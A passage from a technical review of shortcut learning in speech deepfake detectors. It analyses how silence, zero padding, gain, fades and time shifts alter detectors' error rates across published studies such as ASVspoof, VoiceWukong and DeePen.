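The networks did worse than the one given only the silence's duration whenever they lacked reliable access to the silence itself. Shorter slices also contain less speech, which could explain part of the rise in the second column, but trimming whole clips had an even larger effect.

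On the development set, whose spoofing algorithms also appear in training, the EER stayed below 7% in eight of the nine configurations without reliable silence. The networks could evidently recognise familiar generators from other cues, but they needed the silence for unfamiliar ones, because nearly all the otherwise different text-to-speech systems in the evaluation set lacked it.

When Müller and colleagues trained the recurrent network on unedited audio and trimmed only the evaluation clips, its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. RawNet2's EER rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when they trimmed its training audio, although it is unclear from their description whether they also trimmed its test audio. They also gave the larger networks the duration of the silence as an extra input, but this did not help, presumably because the networks could already measure it.

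### Duration and content

In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) separately studied the amount of silence and the faint sounds within it, which trimming removes together. They used a speech detection program to label every 10-millisecond frame as speech or silence, and counted pauses between words as well as silence at the start and end of each clip. On average, about 40% of the frames in genuine clips were silent.

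Using that share as the only score gave an EER of 18.2% on the evaluation set, but results differed by type of system. The EER ranged from 0.2% to 7.9% for the ten text-to-speech systems, and from 46% to 47%, close to guessing, for the three voice conversion systems. Voice conversion starts from a human recording, so its output keeps the original's pauses.

The content of the silence can still reveal converted speech. Real pauses contain room noise, breaths and small sounds such as lips touching. Some generators leave these out, and others replace them with something smoother. Zhang and colleagues trained SENet, a spectrogram network, on clips with all the speech masked, and its EER was 6.24%. When they instead kept the speech and replaced the silence with zeros of the same length, the EER was 3.44%. On unedited clips it was 1.14%.

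The content of silence can be real evidence of synthesis rather than a shortcut, for example when a generator cannot produce a convincing breath. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) describes a detector that weighs each category of speech sound separately. The closures at the edge of silence ranked among the most informative categories, along with consonants such as *t* and *s*, while vowels ranked lower. The duration of silence at the ends of a file is much harder to defend as evidence, because cropping a recording changes it.

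Zhang and colleagues also removed all silence from the test clips, including the pauses, and measured the effect on three detectors before and after retraining.

| Detector | Unedited | Silence removed from test clips only | Silence removed in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.14% | 25.5% | 20.1% |
| LCNN, another spectrogram network | 6.76% | 28.7% | 26.4% |
| AASIST | 1.59% | 23.8% | 21.0% |

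With silence removed, AASIST's EER for one attack, a text-to-speech system based on Tacotron 2, rose from 1.24% to 51.3%, so it did no better than chance at telling that system's speech from human speech. It also rejected more genuine clips at a fixed threshold, as expected if it had been using silence as a shortcut. However, cutting out pauses joins pieces of speech that were never adjacent, and the resulting jumps may disturb even a detector that makes no use of silence.

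The evidence is cleaner for silence at the ends of a clip, because trimming it joins no words together. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports the effects of trimming this silence and the silence between words separately, using the minimum t-DCF, a score on which lower is better and 1 means that the detector contributes nothing. Removing silence between words gave a score of 0.471, only slightly higher than without trimming. Removing silence at the two ends gave 0.908, nearly as bad as the 0.961 for removing both kinds. Most of the loss in performance therefore comes from trimming the ends.

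### Four combinations of training and test audio

Errors may rise after trimming because the network has learned to depend on silence, or because trimmed clips are harder to classify. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, distinguished these causes by training and testing on trimmed and untrimmed audio in every combination.

The median leading silence in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set was 0.77 seconds for genuine clips and 0.05 seconds for spoofed ones. A simple classifier given only measurements of leading and trailing silence had an equal error rate of 18.82% with the silence threshold set 30 dB below the loudest frame, and 23.40% with it set 40 dB below.

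These medians show that a time shift could change the silence in a clip as well as the position of the speech. A zero-filled shift of one second puts more silence in front of a spoofed clip than a typical genuine clip has. Moving the crop one second later would remove all the opening silence from most genuine clips. A circular shift moves silence without changing the total amount, so it should affect a detector that responds to the share of silence less than one that responds to a quiet opening.

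For the main experiment, Elabid and Arar froze WavLM Base, the smaller version of WavLM, and trained a small classifier on the features from each of its twelve transformer layers. They averaged every result over five training runs. Their trimming removed silence from the ends of clips but left pauses within the speech. They also divided every clip by its peak, so differences in peak level could not affect the results. They tested the classifiers on the ASVspoof evaluation set and on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures that was not used in training. The table gives EERs for the layer 4 classifier, which used the average and standard deviation of the features over time.

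| Training audio | Test audio | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Unedited | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Unedited | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Unedited | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

On ASVspoof, trimming the test clips added 6.3 percentage points to the EER of the classifier trained with silence, but only 0.6 points to that of the classifier trained without it. Trimmed clips are therefore not much harder in themselves, and most of the increase comes from a mismatch with what the first classifier had learned. This pattern held at every layer. For classifiers trained with silence, the increase ranged from 6.3 to 19.9 points and was largest at layer 1.

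In the last row, a classifier that was never given the silence makes about four times as many errors on ASVspoof as one that was, so the 1.48% overstates how well the features capture synthesis itself.

On In-the-Wild, trimming the test audio makes little difference. The cue is reversed there, with a median leading silence of zero for genuine clips and 0.24 seconds for fake ones, so a detector that treats a quiet opening as a sign of a real person would be biased toward the wrong answer. The classifier that used silence alone had EERs from 49.20% to 58.48%, about chance level or worse. Trimming both training and test audio lowered the In-the-Wild EER at most layers, but the collection has only 54 speakers per class, and fewer than half of the configurations improved by more than the choice of speakers could explain. At layer 4, the choice of speakers could explain the improvement.

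Trimming at 40 dB also leaves some of the cue. If a faint click precedes the pause before the first word, the program trims only up to the click and keeps the pause. The silence-only classifier, retrained on what remained, still had EERs of 33% to 36%. When Elabid and Arar trimmed more strictly, at 20 and 15 dB, the effect at layers 3 to 5 grew from 6–10 points to 11–19 points. But at 15 dB the program removed a median of 54% of each genuine clip, and the removed audio may well include breaths and weak consonants.

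The effect also varied with the generator. Tacotron 2 attacks were among those that became hardest to detect, as Zhang and colleagues also found. One voice conversion system became slightly easier to detect after trimming, so trimming probably does not just degrade the audio in general.

### Zero padding and the features of speech

Elabid and Arar found that padding a short clip with zeros changes the features WavLM Base computes for the speech itself.

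The cause is the group normalisation after the first convolution, the same step that can cancel a change of volume. It computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over the whole input, including the zeros added as padding.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a channel's output swings evenly about zero with variance σ² while the recording lasts, and is zero during the padding. If the recording fills a fraction p of the window, the variance over the whole window is pσ². The layer then divides by σ√p instead of σ, so the speech comes out stronger by a factor of

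1/√p

In a four-second window, padding makes three seconds of speech come out 1.2 dB stronger, two seconds 3 dB stronger, and one second 6 dB stronger. Adding silence to a clip therefore has the same effect as raising the volume after the first layer. The curved activation function that comes next turns this difference in level into a difference in the pattern of the features.

Elabid and Arar measured how much padding changed the features of the real speech in 500 randomly chosen training clips. They divided the average absolute change in the features by the average absolute size of the original features. At layer 4 the ratio was 0.31 for unedited clips and 0.44 for trimmed ones, which are shorter and so need more padding. For trimmed clips, the ratio was about 0.20 with less than one second of padding and about 0.94 with more than three seconds.

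Programs can supply an *attention mask*, which makes the transformer ignore the padded positions. The mask reduced the two ratios to 0.15 and 0.34 but could not remove the change, because it does not affect the convolutional layers, where the normalisation takes place.

Such large changes in the features need not cause errors, since a classifier can adapt to padding in its training data. When the classifier was both trained and tested on padded clips, its ASVspoof EER was 1.23%, against 1.48% without padding. For a classifier trained on trimmed audio, the EER was 6.42% with padding and 6.44% without. On In-the-Wild, padding made one classifier slightly worse and the other slightly better. These figures don't measure the effect of changing the amount of padding after training, for example when someone crops the clip or the program pads each clip to match the longest one in its batch.

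A property that the network represents can serve as a shortcut only if it also differs between genuine and spoofed clips. A simple regression on the features of any layer could predict a clip's length very accurately, and therefore its amount of padding. But a classifier given only the amount of padding had EERs of 42% to 49%, because genuine and spoofed clips had similar lengths.

### A causal account and a test by intervention

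Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, turned these two requirements into a formal definition. They draw the origin of a recording as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The mechanism that produced the speech, human or machine, leaves two kinds of trace in the waveform:

- Z, the intrinsic traces of synthesis, such as errors in phase
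- C_d, the side effects of a particular production process, such as missing silence or a fixed peak level

A third influence on the waveform, C_i, covers telephone channels and compression, which do not depend on whether the speaker is real. Under this definition, a detector has a shortcut if C_d is statistically linked to the label in the training data and the network's internal features still depend on C_d once Z is known. A detector can perform poorly on telephone speech without having a shortcut, because a new channel or compression method can harm a detector that has learned only Z.

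To check the first condition, they computed eleven acoustic measurements for every recording and compared their distributions in the two classes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Measurements of silence differed strongly between the classes in both the training and evaluation sets of ASVspoof 2019. The difference was smaller in the 2021 evaluation set and almost absent in that of ASVspoof 5, the latest edition of the challenge. Measurements of signal quality differed little between the classes in every set.

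For the second condition, they edited the evaluation recordings and measured how five detectors responded. Every detector combined XLS-R with a graph-based classifier related to AASIST. The edits included four seconds of zeros or noise before or after the speech, and a reduction of the peak to about 0.65 or 0.45 of full scale (−3.7 and −6.9 dB). They kept the threshold fixed and reported the relative change in a cost that combines false acceptances and false rejections:

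δ = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before

For one detector, leading zeros gave a δ of 63.73 and a peak of 0.45 gave 0.22. These figures are weaker evidence that silence matters and level does not than they appear, because the detector's original cost was only 0.004, and dividing by so small a number turns even a small rise into a large ratio. The table converts the published ratios back into costs, for edits made only to the spoofed recordings of ASVspoof 2019. The entries for the two smallest starting costs are approximate because the original figures were rounded.

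| Detector | Unedited | Leading zeros | Trailing zeros | Peak of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen XLS-R, basic augmentation | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Trained XLS-R, basic augmentation | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| The same, with ASVspoof 5 training data added | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| Trained XLS-R, wider augmentation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| The same, with ASVspoof 5 training data added | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

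*Augmentation* means adding altered copies of the training recordings. The basic version added distortion and noise, and the wider one also trimmed silence, among other changes.

On this scale, padding still has a much larger effect than a change of peak level in the first three rows, but the ratio of nearly 300 to 1 between their δ values exaggerates the practical difference. δ also exaggerates the difference between test sets. For the second detector in the table, the δ for leading noise fell from 65.95 on ASVspoof 2019 to 0.67 on the 2021 set, which Rubio and colleagues describe as a sharp drop. In absolute terms, the cost still rose by about 0.20 on the 2021 set, compared with about 0.26 on the 2019 set. Most of the apparent drop occurred because the detector was already doing badly on the 2021 set.

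Only the spoofed recordings changed and the threshold stayed the same, so any rise in detection cost must come from spoofed recordings that the detector now accepts as genuine. In four of the five detectors, adding silence moved the output for spoofed speech towards "genuine", as expected from the difference between the two classes in ASVspoof 2019.

The separate effects of padding each class suggest that the wider augmentation did not free the detectors from the shortcut. Rubio and colleagues conclude that it did, because the cost barely changed when they padded both classes. For the detector in the fourth row, padding the spoofed clips raised the cost by 0.10, and padding the genuine ones as well lowered it by 0.12. With padding, this detector accepted more clips of both classes, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The last detector rejected more of both classes. Both detectors were sensitive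 to added silence, although they had trained on trimmed clips.

### Two confounds in the padding and level tests

The length of the padding makes these results harder to interpret. The detectors take 64,600 samples, and four seconds of zeros occupy 64,000 of them. If the program adds the zeros before cropping the result to its first 64,600 samples, only 600 samples of the original clip remain, or 37.5 milliseconds. The new score would then mainly reflect how the network responds to an almost empty window. Any traces of synthesis outside that window would be lost, contrary to Rubio and colleagues' argument that padding leaves them untouched.

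Trailing zeros avoid most of this problem. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022) reports that genuine training clips in ASVspoof 2019 last 3.39 seconds on average. Adding zeros after a clip of that length keeps all its speech and puts about two thirds of a second of silence where the program would otherwise repeat the opening. For the trained detector with basic augmentation, trailing zeros still raised the cost from 0.004 to 0.18, about 70% of the rise for leading zeros. Silence therefore does have an effect, and the results for trailing zeros are the better guide to its size. The benchmark DeePen also includes a test with inserted silence.

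The test of recording level has the opposite weakness, because it was unlikely to find an effect. Every training clip had the same peak, so these detectors could not have learned that one class was louder at its peaks. Their small response to a lower peak therefore shows that they tolerate a modest drop in volume, but not that a detector trained on clips at their original levels would ignore level. The edit must have reached the networks in some form, since the scores would not have changed at all if the peak had been normalised again afterwards. The largest reduction was only about 7 dB, so the test doesn't show what a 20 dB reduction would do.

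### Changes made in ASVspoof 5

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 tried to prevent such problems in their new database. Its genuine speech comes from volunteers who recorded themselves with many kinds of equipment. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that they removed the silence at the start and end of every evaluation clip. Rubio and colleagues add that the protocol evens out the energy of the evaluation clips.

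In the ASVspoof 5 training set, however, the classes still differ. When Rubio and colleagues added this set to the ASVspoof 2019 training data, the silence measurements and some of the energy measurements separated the classes even more strongly than before. A detector can therefore still learn the shortcut from ASVspoof 5, but the shortcut no longer helps on the test, which makes the test useful for exposing detectors that depend on silence. Yet adding the new data reduced, but did not eliminate, the sensitivity to padding of the detector with basic augmentation, as the table shows.

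### Recording level

There is much less evidence for recording level as a cue than for silence. None of the studies discussed here reports a classifier that uses level alone, although several report one that uses silence alone, and none trains and tests detectors in all four combinations of original and equalised levels. The existing evidence consists of a difference in amplitude between the classes, a few indirect results, and precautions that researchers took when building datasets.

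Lapidot and Bonastre (2023), in *Genuinization of Speech waveform PMF for speaker detection spoofing and countermeasures*, counted how often each possible sample value occurs in the ASVspoof 2019 training set. The distributions for genuine and spoofed speech differed clearly, but they looked very similar once Lapidot and Bonastre removed the parts without speech. Much of the apparent difference in level therefore comes from silence, since a silent stretch contributes thousands of values near zero.

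The same confusion affects any average taken over a whole clip. Suppose two people speak at the same level, but one recording is 40% silence and the other is 10%. The average power of the first is 10·log₁₀(0.9/0.6), or about 1.8 dB, lower than that of the second. A researcher who compared only average power would mistake the difference in silence for a difference in speech level.

The PartialSpoof database contains genuine sentences with synthetic segments spliced in, and the reverse. Its creators set every recording to −26 dB relative to full scale before splicing, without which a sudden change of volume could have marked the joins. In *STOPA*, Firc, Chhibber and colleagues (2025) built a collection of nearly 700,000 clips for identifying which system produced a fake. They examined peak amplitude, energy, silence and duration, then normalised the amplitude and trimmed the ends. They reported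 no differences in level between the synthesisers, so their precautions show that researchers take the risk seriously but don't show that detectors have exploited it.

The ASVspoof 5 results of Rubio and colleagues come closest to direct evidence. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training set to ASVspoof 2019 increased the difference between the classes in some energy measurements, and it also made detectors more sensitive to noise. With noise 5 dB below the speech in both classes, δ was 49.66 for the detector trained on both databases and 5.07 for the one trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone. Rubio and colleagues suggest that the larger training set led the network to use energy as a cue. Other explanations seem at least as likely, because noise at that ratio raises the total power by only 1.2 dB but also fills the pauses and covers faint traces of synthesis.

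A detector for dolphin calls shows most clearly how a level shortcut can arise. In *Dolphin broadband transient vocalization detection in impulsive ambient noise*, Vishnu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on half-second waveforms from the sea around Singapore, where snapping shrimp crackle constantly. Local recordings of dolphins were scarce, so they made positive examples by adding calls to recorded noise. In one version, they scaled each example by the strength of the noise alone. Examples without a call therefore had a standard level, while the energy of the call raised the level of the others. If the call had as much power as the noise, the positive example was 3 dB stronger, and a network could separate the classes by measuring energy alone.

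Scaling each example after adding the call made the energy distributions of the two classes overlap substantially. Vishnu and colleagues show the difference in histograms, but give no error rate for a detector trained on the flawed version. The example shows that an ordinary processing step can create a level cue, but not how strongly a network would use it.

A change of volume might also alter a detector's output through the silence cue. Trimming programs define silence relative to the loudest part of the clip, so a constant gain doesn't change which frames count as silent. A network with stored averages and fixed biases has no such reference. At a gain of 0.1, weak consonants and the ends of words could fall below the level at which its units respond, and the clip might then produce features like those of a recording with longer silences. In a network trained on ASVspoof 2019, that would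 move the score towards "genuine". A fade-in would have a similar effect at the start, since the first tenth of a linear fade is at least 20 dB below full level. Researchers could test this conjecture by comparing how a gain affects two detectors that differ only in whether they were trained on trimmed or unedited clips.

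## Measured effects on deepfake detectors

An edit that raises a spoofed recording's score causes an error only if the score crosses the threshold. Published error rates therefore depend on the researchers' choice of recordings and threshold, as well as the edit.

### From a change of score to an error rate

Suppose a detector scores ten genuine recordings 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5, and ten spoofed recordings from −7.5 to 1.5, also in steps of 1. At a threshold of 1, it accepts one spoofed recording and rejects one genuine one, so the EER is 10%. Now suppose an edit adds 2 to any recording's score. The table shows the results of five ways of testing the edit, where accuracy is the share of all 20 recordings that the detector labels correctly.

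| Recordings edited | Threshold | FAR | FRR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Spoofed only | 1 (kept) | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Spoofed only | 2 (reset to the new EER point) | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Both classes | 1 (kept) | 30% | 0% | 85% |
| Both classes | 3 (reset to the new EER point) | 10% | 10% | 90% |

Editing only the fakes and keeping the threshold triples the false acceptance rate. Editing both the fake and genuine recordings and resetting the threshold leaves the measured error rate unchanged, even though the fakes' scores shift by the same amount as before. If both are edited but the old threshold is kept, accuracy falls by only five points, because the detector accepts two more fakes but wrongly rejects one fewer genuine recording.

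Researchers can edit only the fakes to test how a detector already in use handles altered fakes, or edit both real and fake recordings to test a change that affects every caller, such as a new recording level.

An unchanged FAR doesn't prove that the scores stayed the same, either. If all ten spoofed recordings had scored below −1, adding 2 would have caused no new errors. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026), which tests detectors on speech that changes emotion partway through, avoids this ambiguity by reporting several measures, including the average score change in each class, the EER before and after, and the change in errors at a fixed threshold. The studies of volume and timing report less, so comparing them takes some reconstruction.

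### Constant gain in the tests by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues edited only the spoofed recordings and kept each detector's threshold at the EER point for unedited audio. They tested four detectors published between 2021 and 2023: RawNet2, AASIST, Res-TSSDNet and SAMO. Res-TSSDNet works directly on the waveform, as RawNet2 and AASIST do, and SAMO has AASIST's architecture but a different training method. They used the weights that each detector's developers had released, choosing the best version where there were several.

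All the test recordings came from the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. Wu and colleagues left out the 2021 sets because the detectors did so badly on them even without edits that the effect of an edit would have been hard to see. The table gives the false acceptance rates (FARs).

| Detector | Unedited | Gain of 0.5 (−6 dB) | Gain of 0.1 (−20 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.60% | 2.78% | 36.62% |
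| AASIST | 0.83% | 1.49% | 9.12% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 1.63% | 2.19% | 10.11% |
| SAMO | 1.09% | 3.11% | 7.67% |

At a gain of 0.1, RawNet2 accepted about 23,400 of the 63,882 spoofed recordings, up from about 2,900, an increase by a factor of eight. AASIST's false acceptance rate rose by a factor of eleven, though by fewer percentage points than RawNet2's. With so many recordings, these increases are far too large to be sampling error.

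At a gain of 0.5, the effects were small and mixed. RawNet2 accepted fewer fakes than at the original volume, but its FAR rose steeply at the lower gain. This pattern could arise if the effect depends on how trained weights, biases and stored averages interact, because the score then need not move steadily in one direction as the volume drops. It is harder to explain if quiet audio simply confuses the detector. Only two gains were tested, so the gain at which FAR begins to rise is unknown.

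AASIST and SAMO share an architecture, but halving the amplitude almost tripled SAMO's FAR and less than doubled AASIST's. At a gain of 0.1, AASIST had the higher FAR. A detector's response to volume evidently depends on its training as well as its architecture.

### Stable accuracy in VoiceWukong

The detector tests in VoiceWukong seem to contradict these results. Yan and colleagues ran 12 detectors, including the four above, on clips with gains of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, and concluded that performance was relatively stable. On the English clips, no detector's accuracy changed by more than 3.4 percentage points at any gain.

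But Yan and colleagues edited genuine and spoofed clips alike, and accuracy can stay level while the two kinds of error move in opposite directions. Their published figures are enough to check this. The classes are the same size, so the share of genuine clips that a detector accepts follows from its accuracy A and its F1 score (a measure that combines missed genuine clips with accepted fakes):

genuine clips accepted = F1 · (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

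The FAR is then this share minus (2A − 1). This formula reproduces the FARs and FRRs that Yan and colleagues report directly for clips replayed through a loudspeaker. The table shows the results of applying it to six detectors on the English clips, before and after a gain of 0.5.

| Detector | Accuracy | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawBMamba | 83.1% → 82.1% | 17.1% → 28.9% | 16.8% → 7.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 82.4% → 81.0% | 24.5% → 34.2% | 10.8% → 3.7% |
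| SAMO | 81.9% → 80.0% | 29.5% → 36.3% | 6.6% → 3.7% |
| RawNet2 | 79.9% → 80.1% | 21.0% → 23.5% | 19.2% → 16.2% |
| AASIST | 78.5% → 79.2% | 35.6% → 37.8% | 7.4% → 3.9% |
| AASIST2 | 91.2% → 90.1% | 13.9% → 16.7% | 3.6% → 3.0% |

RawBMamba, a 2024 detector, accepted 29% of the fakes instead of 17%, but it lost only one percentage point of accuracy because it also rejected far fewer genuine clips. Among the eleven detectors other than Res-TSSDNet, which did no better than guessing on these clips, the false acceptance rate (FAR) rose for ten and the false rejection rate fell for ten. On the Chinese clips, RawNet2's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 73.1% even though its FAR rose from 23.6% to 30.8%.

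Halving the amplitude moved scores towards "genuine" in most of these detectors. The conclusion that volume barely matters holds for accuracy but not for the FAR, which is the more important measure for an operator who mainly wants to keep fakes out.

Yan and colleagues also support their conclusion by observing that spectrograms of the same clip at different volumes have a high cosine similarity. This can't establish their conclusion, because multiplying a spectrogram by a constant leaves the similarity between the original and the result at 1, even if a detector responds strongly to the change.

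### Comparing the two studies

The only gain tested in both studies is 0.5. At that gain, SAMO's FAR rose by 2.0 points in the tests by Wu and colleagues and by 6.8 points in VoiceWukong, and AASIST's rose by 0.7 and 2.2 points. RawNet2's fell in one study and rose in the other, by about two points each time. These effects are modest and mostly in the same direction. The large effects in Wu and colleagues' tests come from a 20 dB reduction in volume, and VoiceWukong tests no reduction greater than 6 dB.

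Other differences make an exact comparison impossible:

- **Starting level.** Yan and colleagues first set every clip to full scale, whereas Wu and colleagues started from the ASVspoof recordings. The same gain can therefore leave the speech at different levels.
- **Sampling rate.** The VoiceWukong clips have 22,050 samples per second, and Yan and colleagues gave each detector its usual number of samples. A detector trained at 16 kHz received about 2.9 seconds of speech instead of four, with every frequency in the wrong place relative to its filters.
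- **Threshold.** Wu and colleagues set it on unedited audio. Yan and colleagues set it on their whole collection, edited clips included, which is why FAR and FRR differ even for the unedited clips.
- **Baseline errors.** AASIST accepted 0.83% of unedited fakes in one study and 35.6% in the other. When so many scores already lie near or beyond the threshold, the same change of score produces a different number of new errors.

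The results for the two gains above 1 may reflect clipping as well as higher volume, since Yan and colleagues don't say whether they stored the clips in a format with enough headroom to prevent it. A gain of 1.5 would probably clip only a small share of the samples, because speech peaks are brief, but these results are still weaker evidence about gain than those at 0.5 and 0.75.

### Fades

In Wu and colleagues' tests, fades did as much harm as the 20 dB reduction, and more to three of the four detectors. When half-sine fades, which start and end gently, filled the whole clip, the false acceptance rate (FAR) reached 30.42% for RawNet2, 31.22% for AASIST, 11.55% for Res-TSSDNet and 28.24% for SAMO.

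The five fade shapes differed greatly in their effect, perhaps because they keep the audio quiet for different lengths of time. Wu and colleagues used the fade curves defined in the PyTorch library. The table shows how long each curve keeps a four-second clip at least 20 dB below full level, alongside the FAR averaged over the four detectors. That average was 2.0% for unedited fakes.

| Fade shape | Time at least 20 dB down, at each end | Average FAR |
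|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.05 s | 3.0% |
| Quarter sine | 0.13 s | 6.2% |
| Linear | 0.20 s | 11.4% |
| Exponential | 0.35 s | 20.4% |
| Half sine | 0.41 s | 25.4% |

The detectors accepted more fakes when the fade left longer nearly silent ends, and the fades rank in the same order for each of the four detectors. The total loss of level doesn't explain this, because a half-sine fade has the same average gain as a linear one and keeps slightly more of the clip's power, but its average FAR is more than twice as high.

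The detectors would produce this pattern if they relied on silence. All four were trained on ASVspoof 2019, and a fade gives a fake clip an opening similar to the long silence that Elabid and Arar measured at the start of that dataset's genuine recordings. This explanation isn't proven, because the fade shapes also differ in how quickly the volume changes mid-clip.

VoiceWukong appears to reverse the ranking, with the logarithmic fade doing the most damage and the linear fade the least. When logarithmic fades covered 30% of the clip at each end, RawNet2's accuracy on English fell from 79.9% to 55.0%, and its FAR, calculated as before, rose from 21% to 68%. Linear fades of the same length raised the FAR only to 25%.

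The two studies may use "logarithmic" for different curves. In PyTorch, a logarithmic fade-in rises steeply at the start. Other programs use the name for a fade that changes evenly in decibels and so stays quiet for much longer. Yan and colleagues give no formula, so the two rankings don't establish a disagreement about detectors.

One detector in VoiceWukong, AASIST2, lost only 2.6 points of accuracy under the longest logarithmic fade. AASIST2 begins with wav2vec 2.0 features, and a small loss would be expected if this front end rescales each short stretch of audio separately. However, AASIST2 also differs from the other detectors in size and training, which might also explain the result.

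### DeePen and modulated speech

Müller and colleagues designed DeePen as a penetration test that requires no knowledge of how a detector works. They drew 200 genuine and 200 spoofed clips from ASVspoof 2019 and the same numbers from MLAAD, a newer collection of fakes covering more than 25 languages and 55 text-to-speech systems. They applied 17 edits to every clip, each at a random strength.

Two of the 17 are relevant here. One multiplies the waveform by a sine wave of 0.5 to 5 cycles per second, and the other puts 0.1 to 2 seconds of silence before the speech. None of the 17 applies a constant gain or shifts the whole clip. Müller and colleagues give the accuracy for each class separately, so a rise in one can't offset a fall in the other. The table shows the ASVspoof 2019 results, in percent, for six open detectors and three commercial ones from unnamed vendors.

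| Detector | Fakes, unedited | Fakes, silence added | Fakes, modulated | Genuine, unedited | Genuine, silence added | Genuine, modulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PC-DARTS | 93 | 44 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| RawGAT-ST | 98 | 59 | 94 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| RawNet2 | 93 | 44 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| LCNN | 85 | 100 | 83 | 99 | 11 | 94 |
| WhisperDF | 95 | 95 | 100 | 92 | 88 | 19 |
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | 99 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
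| Commercial system I | 99 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Commercial system II | 96 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Commercial system III | 98 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 83 | 31 |

Each percentage rests on only 100 or 200 clips, so differences of a few points mean little. The large ones are well beyond chance.

Modulation mainly caused some detectors to misclassify genuine speech as fake. Accuracy on genuine clips fell from 92% to 19% for WhisperDF, which uses features from the Whisper speech recogniser, and from 95% to 31% for commercial system III. The three waveform-based detectors at the top of the table changed by at most 13 percentage points. On MLAAD, the wav2vec 2.0 detector's accuracy on genuine clips fell from 93% to 14%.

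If the program multiplies by a plain sine wave, as the description implies, the gain passes through zero between one and ten times a second, and the speech keeps cutting out. A listener would find that strange too, so this isn't an ordinary change of volume. The comparison between detectors still shows that a detector can be very sensitive to a changing gain even when its front end largely cancels a constant one.

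### Added silence

Adding silence before the speech had the opposite effect on most of the open detectors, which missed more fakes. RawNet2 and Raw PC-DARTS recognised 93% of fakes before the edit and 44% after it, while their accuracy on genuine clips stayed at or near 100%. The wav2vec 2.0 detector's recognition of fakes fell from 99% to 74%. Both wav2vec 2.0 and RawNet2 fell further on the MLAAD dataset, from 87% to 17% and from 77% to 14% respectively.

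With up to two seconds of silence added, these detectors mistook more fakes for genuine speech but made no more mistakes on genuine recordings. This suggests that the silence shifted their output towards "genuine", which is consistent with the silence shortcut in the training data. The added silence can also push much of the speech out of a four-second window, but having less speech to examine might be expected to increase both kinds of mistake.

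LCNN, which works on spectral features, did the reverse. After the edit it labelled nearly everything as fake, including 89% of the genuine clips, so added silence doesn't make all detectors accept fakes, even among those trained on the same data. LCNN may have reacted this way because inserted silence consists of exact zeros, whereas real pauses contain room noise. Zeros give the lowest possible value in every band of a logarithmic spectrum, which a detector could easily learn to treat as unnatural.

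The three commercial systems recognised 98% to 100% of the ASVspoof fakes with silence added. On MLAAD, system I's recognition rate fell from 94% to 87%, while the other two systems each recognised 99%. The vendors may trim silence, train on more varied recordings or do something else, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities. It does show that detectors can avoid depending heavily on leading silence.

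### Time shifts

Wu and colleagues' results for time shifts look very different from those for volume. The table gives the FARs for the same four detectors, again with only the fakes edited and the threshold unchanged.

| Detector | Unedited | 0.1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.60% | 4.08% | 3.99% | 2.14% |
| AASIST | 0.83% | 0.60% | 0.75% | 0.54% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 1.63% | 2.38% | 2.25% | 2.15% |
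| SAMO | 1.09% | 0.69% | 1.89% | 1.58% |

Seven of the twelve shifts lowered the FAR. The largest increase, for SAMO at one second, was 0.8 points, about an eighth of the smallest increase caused by a gain of 0.1. The FAR did not consistently rise with longer shifts. An extra 0.8 points is about 500 more false acceptances, so timing did affect the detectors, but Wu and colleagues remark that shifts had little effect.

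Their general explanation of why such edits matter is much better supported for volume than for timing. If changing the sample values were enough to cause errors, a one-second shift should have caused roughly as many as a 20 dB reduction, but it caused fewer.

A lower false acceptance rate (FAR) doesn't necessarily mean better detection. In Wu and colleagues' tests, speeding up or slowing down fakes cut RawNet2's FAR from 4.60% to below 0.5%. But in DeePen, similar changes to genuine ASVspoof clips cut its accuracy from 100% to 14%. RawNet2 evidently classifies sped-up or slowed-down speech as fake even when it is genuine. Its lower FAR after a two-second shift could have a similar cause. Wu and colleagues shifted only fakes, so their figures don't rule this out.

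The effect of a time shift also depends on what fills the gap it leaves. The appendix to CLAD describes the edit as moving all samples forward or backward, but doesn't specify whether the displaced samples wrap round to the other end or are replaced by zeros. The results make wrapping likelier. A two-second shift filled with zeros would put two seconds of silence before the speech. In DeePen, silence of up to that length led RawNet2 to accept 56% of ASVspoof fakes, but in Wu and colleagues' test RawNet2's FAR fell. Zeros at the end would probably have raised it too, judging by the effect of trailing silence that Rubio and colleagues found in other detectors.

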